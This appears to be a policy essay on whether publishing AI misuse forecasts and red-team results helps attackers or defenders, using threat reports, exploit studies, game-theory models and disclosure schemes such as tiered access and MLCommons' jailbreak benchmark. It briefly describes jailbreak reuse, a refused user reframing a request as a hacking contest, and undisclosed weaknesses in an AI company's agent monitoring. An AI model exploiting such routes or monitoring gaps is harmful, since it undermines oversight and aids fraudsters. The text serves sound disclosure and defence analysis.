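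The same report found much less evidence of new methods. The hackers it describes had not gained new abilities from OpenAI's models, and could have got similar help from public sources. In its announcement, OpenAI said that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks". The romance scams in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) fit this description. Scammers in Cambodia targeted lonely men with adverts, fake profiles and a flirtatious chatbot, then invented fees for them to pay. Romance scams long predate AI, so these scammers did not need a forecast to give them the idea.

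Google's clearest example of attackers using published methods comes from *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025). The company's threat intelligence staff reported that some attackers had copied publicly available prompts for getting past safeguards and tried them on Google's Gemini model with small changes. The attempts failed. A later Google report described a China-linked user who was refused help, then presented the request as part of a hacking competition and got further. That user seems to have learned from the refusal rather than from a published method.

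The three companies' reports provide good evidence that attackers use published flaws, software and prompts, and some evidence that they follow talk about detection, but no comparable evidence about forecasts. Propagandists have also used research, or the appearance of it, as cover. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian campaign that ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local staff did much of the research themselves and apparently did not know who employed them. Another Russian operation took academic papers to fill the website of a fake Israeli think tank, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. In these cases published work made a false organisation look respectable,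 and this harm does not depend on how much the work reveals about misuse.

The companies' records are seriously limited because a company sees what people type into its model, but not what they read beforehand. Someone who learns about voice cloning from a risk ranking and then asks for help with a script looks the same as someone who heard about it from a relative. But attackers can be candid. One of the Cambodian workers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as their occupation. If forecasts were an important source of ideas, investigators might expect to see someone paste one into a conversation occasionally. They might also have to look for it, and companies that publish threat reports have little incentive to search for evidence that the reports help criminals.

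By contrast, there is direct evidence that other defenders read these reports. OpenAI credited the detail in Anthropic's public report on an influence operation with helping it link the operation to people OpenAI had banned the year before. Defenders have much more reason than attackers to announce such successes, so this difference in evidence does not show that defenders benefit more.

### Publicity on criminal forums

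Criminals discuss their tools on forums, where researchers can read the discussions without asking an AI company. The best-known case of such a tool attracting publicity is WormGPT, a chatbot that went on sale in 2023 as an unrestricted version of ChatGPT. Security researchers and journalists wrote about it in July, and its seller closed it in August, complaining about the attention.

The name WormGPT was still in use in June 2025, when the security company Cato Networks reported that newer products sold under it were ordinary commercial and open models with altered instructions. Coverage of the original had probably helped make the name worth reusing. This is reasonable evidence that publicity can help sell a criminal product, but not that it led to more crime, since a buyer might otherwise have chosen a product with another name or used a normal chatbot.

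Studies of criminal forums disagree about how interested their members are in AI. KELA, a company that monitors criminal sites, reported in 2025 that mentions of malicious AI tools had risen by 200% during the previous year, and discussion of getting past safeguards by 52%. In January 2025, Sophos, another security company, revisited forums it had studied in 2023 and found that many members were still sceptical of AI, although some had begun to use it for routine work such as sending spam.

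Both can be right, because a mention might be an advert, a complaint that a tool is useless or a link to a news story, so mentions can triple while few people use the tools. More coverage could lead to more talk on the forums, but the release of better models would increase both the coverage and the talk. Neither company's figures separate these causes.

A better study would record the dates on which security companies publicised particular tools, then compare the changes in new discussions, sales and prices after those dates with the changes for similar tools that got no coverage. It would have to exclude posts that only repeat the news. Even then, it would measure what people say in front of other criminals, who may be competitors, customers or undercover police. Leaked private messages would be more revealing, for the same reason that al-Zawahiri's letter was. For example, a researcher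 could search the internal chats of the ransomware gang Black Basta, which were leaked in February 2025, for references to published reports and check what the gang did next.

### From a description to a working tool

At least for software, AI has weakened the older argument for publishing summaries, which was that a summary without a method was useless to people who lacked skill. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested AI models on 15 publicly known software flaws. A system built on GPT-4 successfully attacked 87% of the flaws when given their official descriptions, but only 7%, or one flaw, without them.

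The system was much better at using a known flaw than at finding one, so most of its direction came from the short public description. Critics objected that working attacks for many of these flaws were already on the internet, where the system could have found them. If so, the experiment partly measured the system's ability to find and adapt an existing attack. That is only slightly reassuring for an author deciding what to publish, because real attackers can search the internet too.

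In a larger test, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), Saad Ullah and colleagues used a group of AI agents to try to reproduce 841 published flaws from public records. The agents produced working demonstrations for 428 of them, about 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. The researchers wanted to give defenders material for testing their systems, but the cost would be similar for an attacker.

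These figures are already old. By 2026 the Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic investigated was using AI to look for unknown flaws around the clock, and other attackers needed only two or three hours to go from first access to large-scale theft. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared a year of AI-assisted attacks with a public database of attackers' techniques. It questioned the usual assumption that a person's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques they use, shows how dangerous they are. An author estimating which readers could act on a description should therefore include many more people than would have been sensible in 2020.

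The tests do not show that AI can do the same with any forecast. Software flaws suit AI systems because the system can try an attack, see whether it worked and try again, and the description refers to one particular product. A forecast such as "Voice cloning will be used against banks" gives an AI agent nothing comparable to test, and no program can supply the accomplice or laboratory that some attacks need. A red-team summary that identifies the affected system and the general type of weakness is much closer to the descriptions in these experiments. Leaving out the step-by-step method used to keep most readers from using such a summary, but some of them may now be able to reconstruct the method with AI in an afternoon for a few dollars.

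### Could a risk estimate make a model worth stealing?

A forecast might make attackers want a particular model, as well as help them choose or carry out a crime. Thurnherr (2025) raised this possibility in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, when considering what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, should tell their counterparts abroad.

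Thurnherr sorted information into what the institutes should share by default, what they should normally keep to themselves, and a "gray area" in between. He put risk estimates and forecasts of future models' capabilities in the gray area. Sharing them could help governments prepare and agree about the dangers, but a leaked estimate of a specific misuse might give malicious readers a new incentive to gain unauthorised access to the model. Leaked test results might also direct such people towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising.

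This is an argument about leaks, and Thurnherr did not test it. It applies at least as well to publication, which reaches everyone a leak would reach. It holds only if the attacker learns something from the estimate that the company's advertising has not already made clear, cannot do the job with a model that is easier to get, and has some chance of breaking in. The first condition is often doubtful, because a company that announces its best model yet at hacking has already told thieves most of what they need to know about the model's value, with or without a government institute's estimate.

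People do try to get into unreleased models. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies. He stole access keys from one AI company and then attacked about thirty others in four days. His stated goal was to reach an unreleased version of Claude. He tried more than a dozen ways, and all of them failed. Anthropic did not report why he wanted it. He might have read about its abilities, hoped to sell access or assumed that the next model would be better.

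Researchers could test Thurnherr's claim by counting attempts to gain access to models before and after institutes publish risk estimates for them. Companies already see stolen keys, attacks on their suppliers and requests for models by name. But an estimate often appears at the same time as the model, and the release itself attracts thieves. Researchers would therefore need cases in which the estimate came out some weeks after the model, and similar models with no published estimate for comparison.

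A company could also set up a honeypot by leaving decoy keys where thieves look for them, labelled as belonging to different unreleased models, and recording which ones they tried first. If thieves consistently preferred models with alarming published estimates to equally capable models without them, that would support Thurnherr. If they tried every key they found, as people who steal keys in bulk probably would, the estimates would matter much less than how well the keys were secured.

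## Weighing help to attackers against help to defenders

A forecast that teaches attackers something can still reduce crime if it also prompts defenders to take enough extra precautions. An author can estimate both effects with simple arithmetic, but the result depends heavily on what the attackers would have done without the forecast.

### When defenders can use a forecast

A forecast helps defenders most when it names somebody who can act, a workable defence exists, and publication will release money or authority that was missing. A bank's head of security can use the warning "Banks that accept a customer's voice as proof of identity should add a second check" to decide what to ask for and to support her request to the finance director, whereas "Voice fraud will grow" doesn't identify who should act or what they should do.

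*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) considers when governments should release information that terrorists could use. One example is US-VISIT, an American programme that checked visitors' fingerprints to keep out known terrorists. Lawrence Wein, who also worked on the milk paper, and Manas Baveja took figures on fingerprint readers from a government website and showed that a terrorist could get past the system by deliberately giving poor prints. They also showed that scanning more fingers from anyone whose prints were poor would improve the system, even if terrorists knew exactly how it worked. The programme's managers had never considered the trick, and they were adopting a version of the remedy when Shapiro and Siegel wrote.

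Wein and Baveja could have told those managers privately. Publication adds more when the people who could fix a problem would rather not pay to fix it. Shapiro and Siegel point out that the owner of a chemical plant would pay for repairs after an attack but probably not for the neighbours' long-term medical care, so the owner will spend less on protection than the neighbours would like. An AI company is in a similar position if criminals use its model to defraud other companies' customers.

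Publicity sometimes persuades such owners to act. American power companies kept few spares for the custom-built transformers at important substations, although replacing one could take months. They began to take stockpiling seriously only after many articles had described the weakness. A blackout that affected fifty million people in August 2003 also contributed. Shapiro and Siegel judge that public reports by Congress's auditors helped to overcome the nuclear industry's resistance to stricter security standards. A careful reader could have used some of the published material to work out how many attackers the guards at a nuclear plant were prepared to face. Despite the publicity, the regulator left certain weapons out of its new standard because the industry thought defending against them would cost too much.

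Sometimes the people able to act on a problem do not know that it is theirs. Alaska's main telephone exchange was in Seattle, and officials there did not understand its importance until outside analysts pointed it out.

### A break-even calculation

The expected harm from a misuse route, per attacker, is

share of attackers who choose the route × their chance of success × harm per success

Suppose that 2% of fraudsters try to cheat a bank with cloned voices, and that each attempt has a 10% chance of success. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The bank could halve that chance by ringing customers back on the number it holds for them. If nobody publishes anything, there is a 20% probability that the bank will introduce this check, so the average chance of success is

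0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%

Multiplying by the 2% who try gives 0.0018 successes per fraudster, or 18 for every 10,000 fraudsters.

Now suppose someone publishes a forecast that ranks voice cloning as the most promising fraud against banks. The share of fraudsters who try it doubles to 4%, and the probability that the bank adopts the check rises to 70%. The average chance of success falls to 6.5%, which gives 26 successes for every 10,000 fraudsters (4% × 6.5%). Publication has increased successful fraud, even though it made the bank far more likely to adopt the check.

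The break-even point is 9 ÷ 6.5, or about 1.38. Publication would have reduced fraud only if it had increased the number of attackers by less than 38%. In general, if the defence cuts attackers' success by a fraction *r*, and publication raises the probability of adoption from *a*₀ to *a*₁, the number of attackers can grow by a factor of up to

(1 − *a*₀*r*) ÷ (1 − *a*₁*r*)

before publication does more harm than good. The table gives the largest tolerable increase in attackers for three defences.

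| Effect of the defence on attackers' success | Adoption rises from 20% to 30% | Adoption rises from 20% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Halves it | 6% | 38% |
| Cuts it by 90% | 12% | 122% |

If the bank's check had cut the fraud's success rate by 90%, publication would have been worthwhile even though it doubled the number of attackers. If nothing works against the fraud, any increase in attackers only adds harm. Software patches usually remove a flaw completely, so they belong near the bottom of the table.

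Harm per success does not appear in the formula because it multiplies both sides equally. As Shevlane and Dafoe observe, higher potential harm amplifies the consequences of disclosure, whether they are good or bad. The seriousness of a crime is therefore not by itself a reason for silence, though people often treat it as one. An author who knows only that a misuse route could kill thousands of people can't yet tell whether describing it would lead to more deaths or fewer.

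The increase in attackers is the hardest number to estimate. Researchers have measured increases after the disclosure of software flaws, but nobody has done so for a forecast of AI misuse. The calculation also assumes that defenders act as quickly as attackers. If fraudsters read the forecast in March and the bank introduces its check in September, the average adoption rate for that year will be well below 70%.

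### What the new attackers were doing before

The calculation so far counts every fraudster who takes up voice cloning as an addition to crime, but many of them were probably already committing another kind of fraud. If they give that up for voice cloning, fewer people fall victim to the old fraud, which can reverse the result.

Suppose that without the forecast, the extra 2% would have sent fake invoices and succeeded 8% of the time. That adds 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0016 successes to the case without publication, for a total of 0.0034. With publication, the total is still 0.0026. Publication now leads to fewer successful frauds, because it moves these fraudsters from a method that works 8% of the time to one that works 6.5% of the time.

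But publication increases the expected loss if fewer than half of the newcomers would otherwise have sent fake invoices and the rest would have stayed honest. The same is true if a fake invoice is much less harmful than a voice fraud. If a fake invoice costs its victim £1,000 and a voice fraud costs £5,000, the expected loss per fraudster is £10.60 without publication and £13 with it.

Substitution can also weaken the case for publication. The bank's new check might lead some of the original voice fraudsters to forge identity documents instead, and counting only voice fraud would make this look like a success. Fraud investigators may be able to tell an author what the likely newcomers do now and how often it works, which is easier to find out than how many people will read the document with bad intentions.

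### Attackers who watch the defender

In the bank example, the share of attackers choosing each route was a number to fill in. Game theorists instead model each attacker as choosing a route after seeing what the defender has done.

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, modelled one defender with several places to protect and one attacker who will choose a single target. The defender chooses the defences first, without knowing how much the attacker values each target. The attacker sees how well each place is protected before choosing. In this model, the defender does better by making the defences public, because a defender who acts openly can always choose the same protection as one who acts in secret, and may also find an arrangement that steers the attacker towards a less important target.

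For example, a bank might lose £10,000 from each successful voice fraud and £2,000 from each forged document. The fraudster keeps only £3,000 from a voice fraud because he has to pay accomplices, but he keeps the whole £2,000 from a forged document. Each method works 10% of the time, so he makes an average of £300 per voice attempt and £200 per document attempt, and he chooses voice fraud. The bank then introduces a check that halves the success rate of voice fraud. If it keeps the check secret, he carries on with voice fraud, and each attempt costs the bank £500 on average. If it announces the check, he expects to make only £150 per voice attempt, so he switches to forged documents, which cost the bank an average of £200 per attempt.

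Announcing a defence can also increase the defender's losses. If the fraudster keeps only £1,500 from a voice fraud, he prefers forged documents from the start. If the bank then halves the success rate of forged documents and announces it, he switches to voice fraud. The bank loses an average of £1,000 per attempt, instead of the £100 it would have lost if he hadn't noticed the change. Bier (2005), in an earlier summary also called *Choosing What to Protect*, concluded more generally that a target can be "too secure", because protecting it sends attackers to something that matters more. A defender may therefore do better to leave one target weaker, even when strengthening it would cost nothing.

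Bier also considered targets with different owners. Each owner has a reason to push attackers towards the others, which leads to a "security race" in which the owners together spend too much. American measures to protect the post, for instance, may have moved some of the risk to private delivery companies. The adoption figure in the break-even calculation may therefore overstate the benefit of a forecast. If ten banks respond to a forecast by adding checks, and the fraudsters move to an eleventh, those ten banks' customers are safer but the total loss may have hardly changed.

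This model supports openness about strong defences, but misuse forecasts mostly reveal weak ones. Bier also accepted that secrecy still has a role. For example, if there are too few air marshals to put one on every flight, it makes sense to hide which flights carry them. Openness also fails against attackers who enjoy a challenge, such as hackers who take pride in breaking into the Pentagon.

### When protection gives away a weakness

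Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson assumed that the attacker could see how well protected each target was. Often only the defender knows, and the attacker has to guess from the defender's behaviour. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) studies a defender who knows how vulnerable the sites are and must divide resources among them before an attacker decides where to strike. Spending more on a weak site reduces the damage if the attacker strikes it, but he may also infer from the spending that the site is weak.

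Suppose a bank has ten fraud investigators, with five working on telephone calls and five on documents. A private test then reveals that its voice check fails 20% of the time. If the bank leaves the staff where they are, 30% of its attackers will try the telephone, giving 0.06 successes per attacker on that route. If it visibly moves three investigators to telephone calls, the failure rate falls to 16%, but fraudsters guess the reason and 50% of them now try the telephone, giving 0.08. The bank would have done better to leave the staff alone. If the three investigators could cut the failure rate to 8%, the result would be 0.04 and the move would be worthwhile. (These numbers are also invented, and they leave out what happens to document fraud.)

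Powell found that the answer depends on how much protection extra spending buys. If it buys no more at a weak site than at a strong one, the defender generally does best to hide the weakness by dividing the money the same way whether or not the site is weak. Economists call this *pooling*, because the attacker can't tell a defender with a weak site from one without. If extra spending does more good at weak sites, the defender may do better to spend it there, even though attackers will notice.

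A company that publishes test results regularly can use pooling by always omitting the same categories, whatever it finds, so that readers learn nothing from the omission. If it reports on twelve kinds of misuse every year and leaves one out this year, attentive readers will know where to look. Powell's result is also a reason not to judge a forecast by its words alone. If a forecast names no weakness but causes every bank to advertise for specialists in voice fraud, attackers can learn about the weakness from the advertisements.

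### Secrecy and lies

A defender could also lie about its defences. *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) compared giving attackers correct information about defences, false information and none. Its results suggest that a defender with no private information should always tell the truth, as long as doing so costs no more than lying or staying silent. Attackers in such a model can work out what the defender will do anyway, so the defender gains nothing by hiding it. But a defender may gain from secrecy or deception if attackers don't know its costs or strengths.

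Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, extended this to repeated contests. In each period, the defender pays for either a temporary defence, such as police patrols, or a lasting one, then tells the truth about the choice, says nothing or lies. The attacker updates his beliefs about the defender, decides whether to attack, and, if he attacks, updates them again after seeing the result. Some defenders do better by hiding their choice or lying about it, because attackers can then mistake them for a kind of defender they are less interested in attacking. But if the attacker always finds out afterwards which defence was in place, the deception works for only one period, much as Swire's pit covered with leaves surprises only the first trespasser.

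A forecaster has no good reason to lie to attackers, because defenders read the forecast too, and a false ranking of misuse routes would lead banks to spend money on the wrong defenses. A bank might still reasonably bluff about its own fraud checks.

Related models called *security games* deal with guards who patrol at random. Guo, An and colleagues give an example in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, where a small police station covers three districts and is equally likely to have one or two patrol units. An attacker gains 12 from raiding district A or B if it is unguarded and 2 from raiding district C if it is unguarded, and the police lose the same amount.

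Suppose the station has two units and lets the attacker learn its patrol strategy. Its best plan is to cover A and B seven eighths of the time each and C a quarter of the time, and it then loses an average of 1.5 wherever he attacks. It does better by putting one unit in plain clothes, so that the attacker sees one unit and can't tell whether there is another. He expects to gain 6 from A or B if the station has one unit and nothing if it has two. That averages 3, which is more than the 2 he could get from C, so he attacks A or B. The station therefore leaves C empty, guards A and B all the time, and loses nothing.

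Guo and colleagues then changed one number, so that the police gained 8 from catching the attacker in district C. Openness now gave the police 0.5 on average, because an open strategy could steer the attacker into C, while hiding a unit still gave them 0. They concluded that secrecy works better when the game is close to *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

Fraud is often fairly close to zero-sum, because the thief receives most of what the victim loses. The theft of copper cable from a railway is different. A thief gets the same price for cable from a busy main line as for cable from a disused siding, but losing the main-line cable harms the railway much more, so the railway has good reason to announce that it is guarding the main line.

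Truthful but incomplete information can also deter attackers. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes an imaginary wildlife reserve where two rhinos graze either in the lowlands or in the mountains. A ranger knows where they are each morning and can guard one of the two pastures they are using. A poacher gains 2 by killing an unguarded rhino, loses 1 if she is caught, and loses 0.5 if she goes to an empty pasture.

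If the rhinos are in the lowlands on 55% of days, a raid there is worth an average of 0.05 to the poacher, so she goes every day. The ranger loses 10 for each dead rhino, or 2.75 a day on average. Suppose the ranger instead truthfully announces "lowlands" on 10% of days and makes the same vague statement on all the others. Because the announcements reveal some of the lowland days, the rhinos are equally likely to be in either place on the vague days. A raid on those days is worth zero on average, and the poacher is assumed to stay at home. She attacks only on the days with a clear announcement, and the ranger's average loss falls to 0.5 a day.

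The poacher has to know the ranger's rule, believe it and calculate correctly. Rabinovich and colleagues left the study of how real people would respond to future research. They also showed that in a zero-sum game the ranger should reveal nothing. The example is most relevant to companies that control both a defence and what the public hears about it. An AI provider could truthfully announce how many accounts it closes for fraud without describing how it finds them, and some fraudsters might decide that its model was not worth the trouble. An outside researcher who publishes a ranking does not control any defences, and so has much less ability to deter attackers.

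### Cox's criticism of risk rankings

The break-even calculation has the same form as a formula that American officials have used to set priorities against terrorism, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised that formula in a 2008 article in *Risk Analysis*, and his criticism also applies to misuse forecasts. Attackers choose their targets partly by looking at what defenders have done, but the formula treats the threat to a target as a fixed quantity that an expert can estimate. When defenders act on a ranking of risks, they change the threats it was meant to measure, which can make the ranking wrong.

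Bier gives a similar example from port security. An American programme arranged to screen containers at the foreign ports that shipped 80% of the containers entering the country. This might greatly improve security if weapons smugglers kept using the same ports, but might achieve nothing if they moved to the ports that shipped the other 20%.

Cox also objected that the formula leaves out correlations between its factors. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a bank's voice check is equally likely to be weak or strong. If it is weak, 6% of fraudsters try it and 20% of them succeed. If it is strong, 1% try it and 2% succeed. Multiplying the average share who try, 3.5%, by the average success rate, 11%, gives 0.00385 successes per fraudster, but the correct average is 0.0061. The formula misses more than a third of the successful fraud because fraudsters try the check more often when they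 expect to succeed.

These are good reasons to distrust a ranking as a guide to spending, though attackers do not always adapt quickly. A gang that has trained thirty people to make telephone calls will not quickly switch to document forgery. The EPSS researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had moved to low-scoring flaws. Cox's criticism matters most when a ranking is public, many defenders follow it, and the same attackers could use any of the routes it covers equally well.

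A forecaster can partly address the risk that defences will push attackers elsewhere by asking, for each recommended defence, where attackers would go if everyone adopted it and whether that would be worse. UCL's 2020 ranking of AI-enabled crimes lacked this step. Telling defenders that they can neglect the lowest-ranked crimes is also risky. In the model by Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, the best plan sometimes leaves a target undefended. But *Choosing what to protect*, a later article with the same main title as their paper, reports that the defender in Nikoofal and Zhuang's model, who knows only upper and lower limits for what each target is worth to the attacker, protects every target.

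### Deciding when the numbers are guesses

Forecasters won't know exactly how much publication will increase the number of attackers, but they can more easily judge whether the increase is likely to be above or below the break-even figure of 38%. If the plausible range is 2% to 15%, publication passes the test. If the range is 50% to 300%, it fails unless most of the new attackers would otherwise have been committing worse crimes.

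Shapiro and Siegel offer a simpler rule for cases where even ranges are hard to produce. If attackers probably know about a target already and openness would greatly improve its protection, the government should release the information. If attackers probably don't know and openness would improve protection very little, the government should keep it secret. They suggest judging what attackers know by whether a passer-by could see the weakness or an internet search would find it. For example, anybody can watch chemical tankers pass through Washington by rail, but it would take serious research to discover that airport swabs miss a certain explosive. They suggest judging the likely benefit of openness by whether people could make the system more robust if they understood it better.

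The rule doesn't cover cases in which attackers would learn a lot and defenders would also gain a lot, such as a newly discovered way past the identity checks of twenty banks. Shapiro and Siegel generally expected society to use information better than terrorists could, because society has far more analysts. That was reasonable for small underground groups in 2010. It is less certain for fraudsters who can ask an AI model to read a report and suggest how to use it, although defenders have the same models.

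Some institutions use scoring systems. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from RAND's Meselson Center, calls for researchers to assess possible information hazards when they plan a project, while it is under way, and at the end. They score probability and impact on five-point scales, and a grid converts the two scores into one of four risk levels. Low-risk work can go ahead without restriction, while riskier work may have to omit methods or data. In rare cases the institution may stop a project. An independent group reviews the decisions.

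The main advantage of such a system is that people have to write down their guesses before they know what they want the answer to be. The grid is crude, however. A square that covers probabilities from 1% to 10% and losses from £1 million to £10 million includes expected losses from £10,000 to £1 million, and the grid treats them all alike. It also measures only the danger. The framework is meant to be one part of a wider comparison of risks and benefits, and an institution that looked only at the grid would withhold too much.

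People also tend to guess whatever will get them into less trouble. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials and found that 53% thought a political backlash was very likely if they released information about a weakness and somebody then attacked it. When deciding what to share, 40% gave that possibility a lot of weight. Officials seldom face a backlash for a warning they didn't publish, because the victims don't know it existed. Academics and security companies often have the opposite incentive, since publishing brings them promotion or customers. It therefore helps if different people estimate the gain to attackers and the gain to defenders, and neither has a stake in the outcome.

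When the estimates still fall on both sides of the break-even point, the author can improve the guess that is easiest to check, usually the one about defenders, who are easier to survey than fraudsters. In the voice-cloning example, the author could ring six banks and ask what they would do if the forecast appeared. If most of them would introduce the call-back check within weeks, the 70% figure looks sound, and it would take a 38% rise in attackers to cancel the benefit of publishing. If they say they have no budget until next year, adoption might reach only 30%, and a 6% rise would be enough. If they already ring every customer back, the forecast would not help them.

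## Choosing how much detail to publish

Publishing a forecast in less detail usually attracts fewer new attackers, but it also persuades fewer defenders to act. In the invented voice-cloning example, publication raised the number of successful frauds from 18 to 26 per 10,000 fraudsters because it doubled the number who tried. Suppose a less detailed version raised the number who tried by only a tenth and still gave the bank a 50% chance of adopting the call-back check. There would then be 16.5 successful frauds per 10,000 fraudsters (2.2% trying × 7.5% succeeding), fewer than with either full publication or silence. A version so vague that nobody responded to it would leave the figure at 18.

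### What each choice hides

*Redaction* means removing particular words, figures or images and leaving the rest in place. An author can also remove the names of systems, publish only aggregated information, or give different groups of readers different levels of access.

| Choice | What it hides | Who can still see it |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Nothing | Everyone |
| Redaction | Particular words, figures or images | Anyone the author gives the original |
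| Removing system names | Which product or organisation a finding concerns | Anyone the author tells, and anyone who can work it out |
| Aggregated release | Differences between routes, systems or weaknesses | Anyone with the underlying data |
| Tiered access | Everything beyond the public summary | Vetted readers |

The first four choices give all public readers the same detail, so withholding it from fraudsters also means withholding it from banks. Tiered access avoids this, and a 2025 protein-design study used it for its riskiest data. But it works only if every vetted reader keeps the detail secret. If each reader had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 5% with five readers and 39% with fifty. Vetting also favours organisations the author already knows, so a small regional bank might get only the summary even if its voice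 check is the weakest.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out a form of tiered access for tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse biology. The Forum is an industry body of advanced AI developers. The tests include red-teaming, benchmarks (standard sets of questions) and *uplift studies*, which measure how much better people do a task with a model than without one.

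| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, sample tasks, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods and analysis, techniques for getting more out of a model |
| 3 | The developer and others who need the information to manage the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test data |

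A public report on a benchmark would include one sample question, but with any dangerous detail removed, such as the name of the virus.

A *threat model* describes who might cause harm and how. If it specifies every step, it is close to being a plan. The Forum would share such models with trusted networks, because experts need the detail for technical discussion, but not with the public, because wider circulation could create information and attention hazards. These networks can include government agencies, known researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. For the most severe threats, the Forum would mostly withhold fully specified threat models even from these networks.

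Those who grade AI companies on whether they publish their risk models allow them to remove dangerous details. A company could tell the public that it worries about people with some biological training using a model to solve laboratory problems, and tell only trusted experts which organism and problems it has in mind.

The third tier covers findings about how to exploit a particular model by a particular method. These findings go to people who can do something about them, such as the developer or a national security agency, and may circulate more widely after the developer fixes the weakness. A finding that some model can be exploited can go to the trusted networks if it leaves out the model's name and the method.

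Of the 18 types of information in the Forum's scheme, eight can change tier depending on the result. For example, evaluators should normally say which models they tested, but not if one of them has a weakness that could greatly increase the risk of biological harm. Some experts think evaluators should publish more than usual when they conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since there is less to hide and outsiders must be able to check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, evaluators may publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

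The rule is sensible for a single study. In a regular series, leaving out a model that earlier reports named would point attackers to it, so pooling results is safer. But pooling also withholds some reassuring results from the public along with the alarming ones.

The Forum's advice is also inconsistent about models that the public can already use. In one passage, it favours naming them even if this increases the hazard, because outside security experts can then help. In another, it says evaluators should not publicly disclose that a particular model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. An evaluator who finds such a weakness in a public model can't follow both. It would be better to base the decision on who can repair the model. The developer can fix a hosted model before anyone names it. Naming a downloadable model helps attackers for as long as unrepaired copies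 exist, though it also warns the businesses that run them.

### Public totals and private evidence

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, relies more on aggregation. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tested eight models whose weights anyone can download on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm. The models received the requests first unchanged and then rewritten with known techniques for getting past safeguards, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

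MLCommons publishes each model's overall result, along with results for each category of harm and each broad class of technique, pooled across all eight models. It withholds the rewritten prompts, the specific techniques and the code. It also withholds the 88 results for individual models in individual categories of harm, which make up the 19 public totals (eight for models and 11 for categories). A pooled failure rate of 12.5% could mean that every model fails one time in eight, or that one model always fails and the other seven never do. Knowing which is true would help both an attacker and a company choosing a model for its customers.

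MLCommons held back these results partly because they were not accurate enough. It had only 24 original requests per category, and its automated judges still made more mistakes than it wanted, so it could not calculate proper margins of error. A member organisation argued that such sensitive results should be published only with margins of error, and MLCommons adopted that condition. This is a good reason for caution even if the results would not help attackers, because a wrong figure could lead customers to switch from a safe model to a dangerous one.

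MLCommons plans to publish more of these results once it can measure them better, but not for every category. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, it expects never to release anything more detailed than pooled figures, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and attackers are short of specialised knowledge. For child sexual exploitation, which also received close scrutiny, it expects to publish results for individual models, because child-safety experts advised that these would be valuable to the organisations that respond to abuse. Both categories are extremely serious, but they are treated differently because different people would use the detail.

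MLCommons judged each item by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm, and treated every decision to publish as irreversible. This approach suits biological weapons, but it would block too many useful warnings about ordinary fraud, because almost any fraud can ruin someone.

Withholding the prompts is also meant to stop developers from training their models to pass the test without making them safer in general. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks. But all eight models are downloadable, so a capable attacker can run similar tests and work out which model is weakest for a given purpose. The policy mainly slows down people who lack the skill or patience to run those tests.

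Outside evaluators can also go and work inside an AI company. In an *embedded assessment*, they get access to its internal systems, staff and documents much as an employee would. In March 2026, one person from the research organisation METR spent three weeks testing some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that nobody had known about. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, consider four things the public might get afterwards:

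- no information about the assessment
- a statement that it took place
- a summary report
- a detailed report

They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. A statement without details is of very little use, since a company could issue the same one after an excellent or a terrible result. The company would see each report before publication and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control, so the company couldn't remove a finding merely because it was embarrassing. The evaluators would also tell readers whether any redaction was material to the conclusions.

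That last requirement has almost no downside and addresses one of the main objections to redaction, that readers can't judge what they are missing. Some redactions are still needed. Swire's model suggested that secrecy is most valuable for monitoring, which is also one of the three areas that Charnock and colleagues most want evaluators to examine. A public report might have to describe a gap in monitoring only in general terms until the company closes it.

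The Forum would share information more widely only when it is highly confident that doing so is safe, whereas Charnock and colleagues would publish a detailed report by default and make the company justify each removal. The difference is reasonable, because the Forum is mainly worried about people who want to make biological weapons, while embedded assessments are meant to check whether companies manage their own risks properly. An author should use the Forum's default for the few passages that could contribute to a catastrophe, and Charnock and colleagues' default for everything else.

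### The covert tests of four AI platforms

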